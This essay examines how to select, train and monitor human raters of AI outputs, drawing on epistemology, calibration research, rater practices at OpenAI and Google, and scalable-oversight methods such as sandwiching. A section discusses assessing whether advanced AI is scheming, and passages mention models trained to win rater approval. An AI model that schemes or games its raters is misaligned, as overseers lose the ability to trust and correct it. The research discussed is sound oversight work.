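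A good record also doesn't entitle anyone to ignore evidence about the case at hand. Beddor describes a museum visitor who sees a red sculpture and then hears from a staff member that it is white and lit by red lamps. Even if the visitor has excellent eyesight and the staff member is mistaken, the visitor should no longer be sure that the sculpture is red. Likewise, if an engineer reports that the bank program crashed this morning, the biologist's 90% hit rate is no reason to accept the program.

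### Computations that nobody can follow

In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. A simulation of the climate or a new material can involve so many steps that nobody could follow them all, even with the full program. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process.

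They name four kinds of evidence for reliability. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether the results hold when the model's assumptions change. They can look at how well earlier simulations of the same kind worked, including the failures, and they can draw on experts' knowledge of the subject and the methods. In 2021 Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma extended the argument to medical AI, where doctors may have to rely on a system whose workings they can't inspect.

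The biologist's 180 correct verdicts are evidence of the third kind, a history of success and failure. Some of the other evidence requires people with more understanding, since an engineer has to know what the equations mean to verify that a program solves them, and an expert has to know which assumptions are worth changing. Computational reliabilism therefore lets people trust a result without following every step, but it still requires some understanding. Someone who wants to rely on a rater could look for similar support beyond the hit rate, for example by asking engineers whether the biologist's cue, careful error handling, is likely to go with sound programs.

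### Reliable at what?

Every hit rate belongs to a class of cases, and someone has to choose the class. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who used it to argue against reliabilism in 1998, describe a man named Smith who looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree outside. The process he used can be described as vision, vision in good light, or recognition of maple trees on sunny afternoons. Each description may have a different hit rate, and reliabilism alone doesn't determine which rate decides whether Smith's belief is justified.

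This is a practical problem for raters. Suppose the biologist's 200 verdicts break down as follows. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each hit rate.

| Class of programs | Correct verdicts | Hit rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reference programs | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85–94% |
| Up to 1,000 lines | 147 of 150 | 98% | 94–99.6% |
| More than 1,000 lines | 33 of 50 | 66% | 51–79% |
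| More than 1,000 lines, moving data between databases | 4 of 8 | 50% | 16–84% |

The bank program has 3,000 lines and moves data between databases, so it belongs to three of the four classes. The 90% figure is precise but comes mostly from short programs. The 50% figure comes from the most similar programs but is imprecise because there are so few of them. Narrowing the class further eventually leaves only the bank program, and nobody knows whether the biologist is right about it.

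James Beebe proposed a rule for choosing the class. Simplified, it picks the broadest class that contains the case and can't be divided by any feature that changes the hit rate. Program length changes the biologist's hit rate, so the tester should separate long programs from short ones. If the hit rate is the same for programs with English and French comments, the tester can keep those together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or narrows it until reliability means only being right in this one case. A simpler problem is that the tester can divide the programs only by features they have thought of and for which they have enough examples to compare.

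Goldman later argued that people manage well enough without a precise class. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots at the local gym, he can call her reliable without specifying exactly how she throws. That seems right as long as she keeps playing in the same gym. Henry would have to guess how well she shoots outdoors in a strong wind, and the person who sends the biologist a new kind of program has to make a similar guess.

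The chicken sexers, for example, reported over 99% accuracy at work but scored 72% on the pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated that the sexers would have scored about 84% if each type had appeared as often as it does in ordinary flocks, so the choice of types explains roughly half of the gap. The researchers suspect that the rest came from using pictures instead of live chicks. All five professionals misclassified a picture in which the camera angle made a female's bead look round.

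A single unusual feature can stop people from recognising something familiar. Horsey tells of birdwatchers who gathered to see a distant wading bird whose overall look none of them recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. The birdwatchers noticed that something was odd, but a rater may not, and will then judge an unfamiliar kind of output with the usual confidence.

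Hit rates also change over time. A rater who judged the outputs of last year's AI system accurately may do worse with this year's, especially if developers have trained the new system to win such raters' approval. Testers should therefore write down which systems, tasks, time limits and aids a record covers before they look at the results, so that they aren't tempted to choose whichever set of cases gives the best hit rate.

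### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied how experts such as firefighters use it well. The two psychologists tried to settle their differences and found that they largely agreed. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an intuitive judgement deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn them through practice with prompt, clear feedback.

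An experienced nurse can sense that a baby is seriously ill, because infections have early signs and the nurse soon learns which babies were ill. Experts who predict political events many years ahead also have practice, but history may not contain usable cues. Kahneman and Klein also warn that feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Their example is an early 20th-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. His hunches came true because he infected the patients by examining their tongues with unwashed hands.

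Someone planning a rating task can turn these conditions into questions:

- Does anything the rater can see go together with the output being right? If the only difference between a sound program and a faulty one lies in how it handles a file that the rater never sees, practice won't help.
- Do raters learn whether their verdicts were right, and soon enough to remember what they noticed? A fault that appears in the next leap year comes too late.
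- Does anyone check the outputs that raters reject? If not, they can't learn that they are too strict.
- Could the rating bring about the result that seems to confirm it? If a developer gives extra testing and repairs to every program that a rater likes, those programs will work better whatever the rater's skill.

A developer can use the answers to judge whether training raters is likely to be worthwhile, but not as a substitute for a test. A rater may have had years of good feedback and learned little from it. Where reference items exist, the tester can measure the hit rate directly. The questions matter most where reference items are scarce or differ from the real task.

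Raters can't rely on their own certainty to answer these questions. Kahneman and Klein point out that correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same. People often feel sure because the information they have is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. A fluent, internally consistent AI output can therefore make raters more confident than its evidence justifies. Training can improve their calibration, but only if they can check their confidence against known answers.

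### Experts who could not predict the winner

Experienced people seem to have learned very little about predicting the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and counts how many in each group buy something or sign up. Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, to look at both versions and predict the winner (*The Judge Knows When It Knows*).

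The practitioners judged 50 real tests with statistically significant results. The original page had won half of them, and the new version had won the rest. Dooskin excluded people who had studied the library the tests came from, and dropped answers about tests a participant recognised. The practitioners were right in 48.5% of the remaining 740 answers, about the same as chance. They did no better when highly confident (49.3%). The majority picked the winner in 24 of the 50 tests.

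Yet they agreed with one another far more than chance would explain. Dooskin estimates that the 15 experts were equivalent to about two independent ones, because they shared so many errors. They seem to have had similar ideas about what makes a good page, and those ideas had little to do with what visitors did.

Dooskin's explanation is that a page's appearance doesn't determine how it will perform. If so, the task fails the first condition, valid cues. An AI model that judged pages from the same library did only slightly better than chance, and it wasn't clear that the model beat chance on the tests with significant results. Knowing the type of change a company had made to the page hardly helped either.

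The second condition is harder to assess because Dooskin didn't measure how much feedback the practitioners had received. People who run A/B tests see results, but these can mislead. Of the 336 tests in the library with a declared winner, 148 had no statistically significant difference between the versions, so anyone who learned from the declared winners would have been learning partly from noise.

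Dooskin calls the result exploratory and works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI-based predictions of this kind. With only 50 tests, the practitioners' true hit rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 58%, so they may have a little skill. Even a 58% hit rate would be a poor basis for choosing a page when a company can run the test instead.

The calibrated reliability standard handles this case well. A tester who scored these practitioners against known results would not rely on their verdicts, and a practitioner who learned from the test would answer "50%" more often. A test of understanding might be easier to pass, because experienced designers can usually give sensible reasons for preferring a page, and those reasons would sound correct to a tester who held the same beliefs about good design.

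### When nobody can safely find out

A poor prediction about a web page does little harm, and the next A/B test can correct it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI alignment research lacks this protection. They imagine a developer that uses AI systems to study whether the next generation will be safe. The research produces an overall assessment, which gives the probability that the new system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). People then have to decide whether to believe the assessment.

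That decision depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong. Researchers can't safely test an advanced system where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much these reveal about the real system, and combine many results that may all share a hidden assumption.

The second task can go badly wrong even if every study is sound by its own standards. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of scheming at 50%. Ten studies then give reassuring results. In each study, a safe system would always produce such a result, and a scheming one would produce it a quarter of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption that would let a scheming system pass every time,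 the chance of scheming falls only to about 9%.

Scientists have often misjudged whole bodies of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Later experiments and theories corrected them, but in alignment the correction could come too late.

This is a serious problem for the calibrated reliability standard, because no tester can assemble 200 earlier assessments of very advanced AI systems with known outcomes. Even a modest demand, such as 95% confidence that a rater is wrong less than 1% of the time, would require about 300 correct verdicts in a row. Developers won't build that many generations of AI systems in time, and a single mistake could lead to the disaster that the assessment was supposed to prevent.

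Testers could instead build a record on substitute tasks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research projects whose results the AI system hasn't seen. Both have known answers, so raters could be measured on them. Developers also get feedback from current models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot because their output includes open statements of intent or obvious deception. But the generality problem is hardest here, because someone has to judge whether success on these tasks carries over to the real one without any results from the real one.

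The understanding standard doesn't depend on past outcomes in the same way. If a safety argument contains a mathematical proof, or a claim about what some code does, a competent person can check that part before anyone deploys the system. Bowkis and colleagues accept that experts can reliably agree about such tasks. So the lack of safe feedback, by itself, rules out only the demand for a track record.

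Their other claims also count against requiring raters to understand. If the argument for a system's safety uses concepts that people can't grasp, no rater can meet that requirement. If people can follow the argument but their judgement is systematically flawed, they may understand every study and still combine the results badly. Physicists who believed in the aether, for example, understood their theory very well and were still wrong.

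Bowkis and colleagues support their claim with argument rather than experiment, and how often human judgement would fail in this way is still unknown. If they are right, raters can properly vouch for parts of a safety assessment if they have checked those parts or have a good record on similar ones, but neither would justify vouching for the overall probability. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that choosing and training better judges would be enough, and look to methods that break the assessment into questions people can judge more easily.

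## Choosing raters and training them on questions with known answers

Calibrated reliability depends on testing with reference items, so whoever runs a rating project has to find suitable people, train them, and keep testing them once they are at work. A complete procedure has eight steps:

1. Collect reference items. Experts settle the correct verdict on each one. The tester keeps separate sets for screening, training and later checks, so that nobody takes a test after seeing the answers.
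2. Screen applicants on items like the ones they will rate.
3. Train those who pass. They rate an item, then see the correct verdict and the reason for it.
4. Ask for a percentage confidence with every verdict. A scale from 1 to 5 is harder to test, because nobody can say how often a "4" ought to be right.
5. Score the confidence and the verdict together, and show raters how often they were right at each level of confidence.
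6. Mix hidden reference items into the live work.
7. Watch the results for drift, a gradual change in a rater's accuracy or confidence.
8. Retrain raters who get worse, and remove those who don't recover.

Luck can distort the screening. If 100 applicants are each right 80% of the time, about seven of them will get at least 19 out of 20 items right. Those seven may look like 95% raters, but they will still be right only about 80% of the time on later work, so a second test on fresh items is worthwhile. The answer key can also be wrong. If it has mistakes on 5% of the items, a perfect rater scores 95%, and raters who learn the mistakes in training score higher. When several good raters get the same item "wrong", an expert should check it again.

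### How developers have chosen raters

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, reports that developers commonly screen raters by how much they agree with other raters and with experts. Agreement with experts is better evidence that a rater is right, as long as the experts themselves are right.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes in detail how OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI's researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive requests, which the researchers marked out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive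 speech. OpenAI used soft cutoffs of about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, and made the final choice subjectively.

The test suited a project in which raters judged tone and offensiveness as well as facts, but it did not test specialist knowledge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey about themselves, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate.

OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3%. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers had agreed about 73% of the time. Screening did not produce a group that agreed more, though OpenAI had also selected for other things. None of these figures measures how often the raters were right. They also include some agreement by chance, which statistics such as kappa correct for.

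The correct verdict also depended on the instructions. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness first when it collected training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases for the final evaluation. Suppose one answer solves the user's problem but contains a small false claim, and another is accurate but of little use. The correct choice could change from the first answer to the second when the instructions change. A developer who revises the instructions therefore has to revise the reference items too, and can't assume that a rater's old record still applies.

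More recent accounts describe much larger workforces. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. The summary is a modest test of understanding, because a reviewer can see whether the rater misread the request, but it doesn't test whether the rater can tell if an answer is correct. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects involve more than 10,000 contractors, including some who review others' work.

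A *Guardian* article that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) describes thousands of Google raters checking and correcting answers on subjects including medicine, architecture and astrophysics. Some had ten minutes for each task.

### Tasks outside a rater's expertise

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had changed the rules for contractors who rated its Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. Under the old rules, contractors skipped a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new wording: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge.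 They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. This answers part of the objection, since a rater who knows no medicine can still judge whether an answer about a heart drug is easy to read. But if the rater gives one score for the whole answer, a clear explanation can raise the score of an answer that recommends a dangerous dose. The note about missing expertise helps only if someone acts on it, for example by ignoring the rater's accuracy score and sending the answer to a doctor.

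This rater would have to skip the medical part under the understanding standard. Calibrated reliability would let the rater judge it if, on medical questions with known answers, the rater was right often enough and less confident on the harder ones.

Skipping can also make a record look better than it is. Suppose a rater answers 120 of 200 reference items and gets 114 right. The hit rate is 95%, but the rater has skipped 40% of the items. A tester should report both figures and occasionally require a verdict on skipped items, to find out whether the rater skips the ones they would get wrong. InstructGPT's raters could skip requests that were very unclear, but skips for that reason are weak evidence about a rater's expertise.

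### Scoring confidence

Raters may exaggerate their confidence if they think that expressing doubt will lose them work, and a badly chosen scoring formula makes this worse. Suppose a rater gains as many points as their stated percentage for a correct verdict and loses as many for a wrong one. A rater who is right 70% of the time would then get the highest expected score by claiming 100% confidence, which earns an average of 40 points per item, compared with 36 for claiming 90% and 28 for claiming 70%.

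A proper scoring rule gives raters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If c is the stated confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, the score for one verdict is

(c − 1)² if the verdict is right, and c² if it is wrong.

Lower is better. The rater who is right 70% of the time now expects

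- 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 when claiming 90%
- 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 when claiming 70%

For any hit rate h, the expected score equals (c − h)² + h(1 − h). The rater can reduce the first term to zero by setting c equal to h, so honest reporting gives the best expected score. The second term depends only on how often the rater is right. Always answering "50%" also gives a score of 0.25, so this rater's overconfidence cancels out the whole benefit of being right 70% of the time.

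A tester can also use the Brier score to separate calibration from discrimination. For this, raters state the probability that each output is sound, and the tester groups together all the outputs that received the same probability. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that

average Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of sound outputs among those given that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall share of sound outputs, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of items and equals 0.25 when half of them are sound.

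Suppose a rater sorts 200 programs, half of them sound, into two equal piles, "probably sound" and "probably faulty". Training could improve the result in two ways:

| Rater | Stated chance of being sound | Actual share sound | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% and 10% | 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Better calibrated | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
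| Better at discriminating | 100% and 0% | 80% and 20% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The two improved raters have similar scores, but only the rater in the last row classifies more programs correctly. A developer who needs correct verdicts should prefer that rater.

Poor calibration is also easier to correct than poor discrimination without retraining the rater. If only 70% of the reference items a rater marked "90%" were correct, and the set was large, the developer can read the rater's "90%" as 70%, as long as the pattern holds for new items. But if a rater gives a sound program and a faulty one the same probability, the developer can't tell them apart by adjusting the probabilities.

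### Whether training works

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best evidence for training. Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock reported in 2016 on four years of the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned volunteers to training or to a control group. The training in probability and common errors took less than an hour. Each year, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. They were predicting future events, so they couldn't have improved by remembering answers.

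Telling people whether they were right after each question may improve their calibration much less than showing them their overall pattern of errors. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which neither question-by-question feedback nor proper scoring rules improved calibration. Training that helped usually combined expert instruction with feedback on each person's own pattern of errors, such as "when you say 90%, you are right 70% of the time". A tester often needs 100 or more answers from one person to estimate that pattern. In a 1980 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback.

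*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* tested a cheaper method, in which people learn by seeing how confident an AI system is. In the experiment, 300 participants with no medical expertise looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 pictures and saw the correct answer after each one. Then they practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time and displayed its prediction after every judgement. Finally, they judged new pictures without feedback or AI.

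All participants saw the same system's predictions, but in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system because its developers had trained it on human probability judgements. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The last group saw only the predicted category.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups hardly changed. On the curve the researchers fitted to the answers, a stated 90% corresponded to a true chance of about 68% before the practice and 77% after it, so these participants were still badly overconfident.

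Their discrimination rose only from about 0.058 to 0.068, a gain not clearly larger than in the other groups. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups, from about 70%. Since half of the cells were blasts, the parts add up to an average Brier score for the cautious group of about 0.255 at the start and 0.22 at the end. At the start, they would have scored slightly better by answering "50%" every time. About two-thirds of the improvement came from calibration, so they mostly learned to give less extreme answers.

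A developer could have achieved much of that with arithmetic. The training is still useful when raters have to decide for themselves whether to ask for help or skip an item. But it probably would not suit every rater, because the cautious AI system helped people who were too sure of themselves and might make an underconfident rater worse.

People can also learn to correct for an AI system's misleading confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw a simulated AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and someone who knew exactly how to interpret its confidence could have judged it correctly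 in 97% of trials.

| AI's stated confidence | Participants' accuracy in trials 1–10 | In trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher confidence meant more errors | 42% | 69% |

Most people quickly learned to discount an overconfident AI, and the whole session took a median of nine minutes. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Its members had started with the reasonable belief that a confident answer is more likely to be right, and many never reversed it.

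This is a real gain in discrimination, but the task was unusually easy to learn. It had one clue, which worked the same way throughout, and it gave immediate feedback, so it met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition. A rater reading a long AI-generated report has many possible clues and may never find out which ones misled them.

With a harder task, even seeing the answers can help surprisingly little. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), 110 people judged whether videos were real or deepfakes, which are videos generated or altered with AI. They judged 40 videos from each of two collections, learning the correct answer after every judgement, and then judged the same videos again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other.

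On the first collection, participants reversed 27.6% of their verdicts. Given the overall gain, about 16% of all verdicts must have changed from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. Participants caught more fakes the second time without rejecting more real videos, so they had not simply become more suspicious. But they may have remembered some of the answers, and no group watched the videos twice without feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have judged new videos.

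They were also overconfident by 12 to 13 percentage points. Hashmi and colleagues asked for only one confidence rating, at the end, so the experiment can't show whether people were more confident when they were right. A training programme should ask for a confidence rating after every item.

### Checking raters during live work

Raters may try harder on a test than in their routine work. Reference items hidden in the queue measure routine work, but only if they look like the live items. If reference items are all shorter than live ones, or come back every few weeks, raters will learn to recognise them. Testers should retire old items and keep adding new ones.

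Hidden reference items quickly expose raters who aren't trying. One contractor, who had rated outputs for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. A rater who chooses at random between two answers has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more out of 20 reference items right, and one who always picks the worse answer will get almost all of them wrong.

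A gradual decline in a rater's accuracy takes longer to detect. Suppose a rater handles 40 items a day, and one in 20 is a hidden reference item. That gives 50 results in five five-day weeks. The developer investigates whenever a rater makes ten or more mistakes in a block of 50. A rater who is still right 90% of the time will trigger an investigation in only 2.5% of blocks. A rater who has slipped to 75% will trigger one in 84% of blocks, but the developer may have used five weeks of poor ratings by then. More hidden items would shorten the delay, but the developer would have to pay for more ratings of outputs whose quality it already knows.

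With ten blocks a year, even a rater who stays at 90% has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. An alarm should therefore lead first to another test, and to removal only if the poor results continue. A retrained rater needs a test on items they have not seen, because they may remember the old answers.

A rater's hit rate can also fall because a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old one. A tester can check for this by mixing reference items from both models. If the rater's accuracy holds steady on the old model's outputs but falls on the new model's, the rater needs training on the new kind of mistake. If accuracy falls on both, tiredness or carelessness is more likely.

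### Raters who use AI

If raters pass the screening test alone but later ask a chatbot for every verdict, their test results no longer measure how reliable their verdicts are. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to share its errors.

In September 2026, Cox reported that companies that supply contractors to OpenAI had fired several of them for using AI in their work. The report covers training work in general, including written responses, and does not establish how many ratings came from AI. One contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

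The people who check for AI use are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They can't use AI detection software either, because the instructions describe it as unreliable. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and have to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. They must not tell contractors what gave them away. Most of these signs appear only in written text, and a rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on one doesn't write any.

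Hidden text can catch some annotators who use chatbots. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), annotators compared pairs of research plans written by AI. After one annotator was caught using a language model in a pilot, the researchers added instructions in white text on a white background. A reader would not notice them, but an annotator who copied the whole task into a chatbot would copy them too, and the chatbot's answer might reveal this. The method would not catch annotators who retype the question or photograph the screen.

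Estimates of how many online workers use AI vary, and mostly concern writing. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimated that AI wrote about a third of the text in a task where workers summarised research abstracts. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut this share by about half. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 people on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. Nearly a third said they had used language models for some open-ended survey questions, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often.

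Prolific's own study found much less cause for concern. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the company tested its checks by having four chatbots and an AI agent each complete a survey 25 times. The study's human participants all had high approval ratings from earlier work, so they may have been more honest than average. Sean Westwood, a political scientist whose research had raised concerns about AI in surveys, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detection tool.

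Both standards can allow raters to use AI help. A developer can permit it openly and test the rater and the AI system together, so that the record reflects how they will actually work. When a rater uses AI secretly, the developer can't do this and, under the understanding standard, also can't tell whether the rater has understood anything.

### How many reference items a tester needs

A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence that a rater rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that a rater's error rate is below 1%. A rater who errs exactly 1% of the time has a 99% chance of getting each item right, so the chance of getting n items right in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The tester needs this to fall below 5%:

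0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

That requires 299 items without a mistake. If the rater makes one mistake, the requirement rises to 473 items, and with two mistakes it rises to 628. The numbers depend heavily on the error rate that the developer is willing to accept:

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Items needed without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
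| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At ten minutes an item, 299 items take a rater about 50 hours. Even good raters will often fail. Someone with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of answering all 299 items correctly. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer to such a rater but costs more to run.

The mix of items also matters. If 90% of the reference items are sound, a test of 299 contains only about 30 faulty ones. A rater who gets everything right has then shown, with 95% confidence, only that they accept fewer than about 10% of faulty outputs. To bound that rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 faulty items. The tester can get enough by including a higher share of faulty items than the rater will meet at work, but this can disturb calibration, because a rater used to frequent faults may start to expect them everywhere. It is safer to measure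 calibration on a realistic mix.

These figures all assume that the items are a random sample of the kind of output the rater will judge, and that mistakes are independent. If 299 reference programs came from the same three templates, a rater who understood the templates could judge every one correctly and still misjudge a program written another way. A tester who wants the same assurance for programs, medical answers and legal advice needs 299 items of each.

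### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A tester can't collect any reference items for outputs that nobody can check. Many hopes for trained judges depend on a plan Bowman describes, in which developers would train judges extensively in fields where people can check the answers, then have them judge questions in a much harder and less familiar field. He called it "a big open question" whether this works.

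He also worried about blind spots, which are topics or types of argument on which people keep making the same mistake even after repeated correction. A judge could finish training with an excellent record and still have a blind spot if it mattered only in the harder field.

The training experiments offer little evidence on this kind of transfer. Hashmi and colleagues showed people the same videos twice. Li and Steyvers used the same AI system, with the same relation between confidence and accuracy, for all 50 trials. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* used new pictures in the final phase, but they were also of white blood cells. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project faced new questions every year, and the project's results support transfer to new questions of a familiar kind.

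Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested transfer more directly. After participants had improved on one type of question, the researchers gave them several other tasks that also required probabilities. Calibration improved modestly on several tasks and not at all on two. A shorter version of the training produced the same pattern. Training can therefore carry over to some new tasks, but a trainer can't assume it will carry over to a particular one.

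In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. This is good evidence that what a model learns from some raters transfers to others, but the experiment didn't test whether any of the raters could judge a harder subject.

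The most direct test is to hold out whole domains. Suppose a developer has reference items in programming, medicine, law, finance and chemistry. Raters train on the first four and then judge chemistry, for which the tester has the answers but has given them no feedback. Other raters leave out a different domain, until every domain has served as the test. Splitting the items at random within each domain would not work, because raters would have practised on chemistry before being tested on it.

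The held-out questions also have to be ones the raters can't check themselves. GPQA, a question set from Bowman's colleagues, could serve this purpose. People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the questions, and other experts in the same subfield could answer them. Experts in other subjects did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. A physicist can hardly check an answer to one of the chemistry questions, but the tester knows the correct answer.

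Three comparisons make the result easier to interpret. New items from the training fields show how accurate the raters are in subjects they have practised. An untrained group shows how well people do in chemistry without the training. The raters' confidence shows whether they recognised that they were less reliable in chemistry. Suppose trained raters are right 88% of the time in the fields they practised, with an average confidence of 87%, and right 65% of the time in chemistry. If their confidence in chemistry falls to 66%, their calibration has transferred even though their accuracy has not, and a developer can give their verdicts less weight. If their confidence is still 84%, the developer cannot tell from their answers that they are less reliable in chemistry. If untrained raters also score 65%, the training made no difference to accuracy in chemistry.

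The tester should also look for chemistry questions that most of the trained raters get wrong with high confidence. These may reveal a blind spot that doesn't show in the average. If further training on similar questions doesn't reduce the errors, developers shouldn't rely on these raters for that kind of question.

Five fields provide only five tests of transfer, however many items each contains. By the earlier calculation, training would have to succeed in 29 randomly chosen fields in a row before a developer could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 10% of them. Fields with answer keys are also not a random sample, because someone has to be able to work out the answers. A tester can partly allow for this by training raters on the easier fields and holding out the hardest one that has a key, so that the test at least moves from easier questions to harder ones, as real use will.

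## Helping raters with AI critiques and debates

Training can't make every rater an expert in every subject, so developers also give raters help while they work, usually from another AI system. The helper may point out faults, look up evidence, rate some of the items itself, or argue with a second AI system in front of the rater. Raters with such help may be right more often because it shows them why an output is right or wrong, or because it gives them an answer to copy. Since a rater who only copies adds nothing to the helper's judgement, experiments have to compare the helped rater with the helper alone, as well as with an unaided rater.

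### Testing aids while experts can still mark the results

Researchers have to test an aid on questions that its users can't answer but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed using tasks on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than experts. The design is known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

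1. Researchers choose a task, such as giving medical advice, that experts can do reliably and that non-experts can't.
2. The non-experts do the task with the model and the aid under test. They get no help from the experts, and can't look anything up in what experts have written.
3. They stop when they are convinced that their results are good enough.
4. Only then do the experts mark the results.
5. The researchers improve the aid and repeat the experiment, until non-experts succeed at the first attempt on a wide range of tasks.

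The third step is there because raters who work without an answer key will have to decide for themselves when to trust a result.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, using answer keys instead of experts and an ordinary chat with an AI assistant as the aid. Some participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. Others had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story.

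| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI model alone, with the best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

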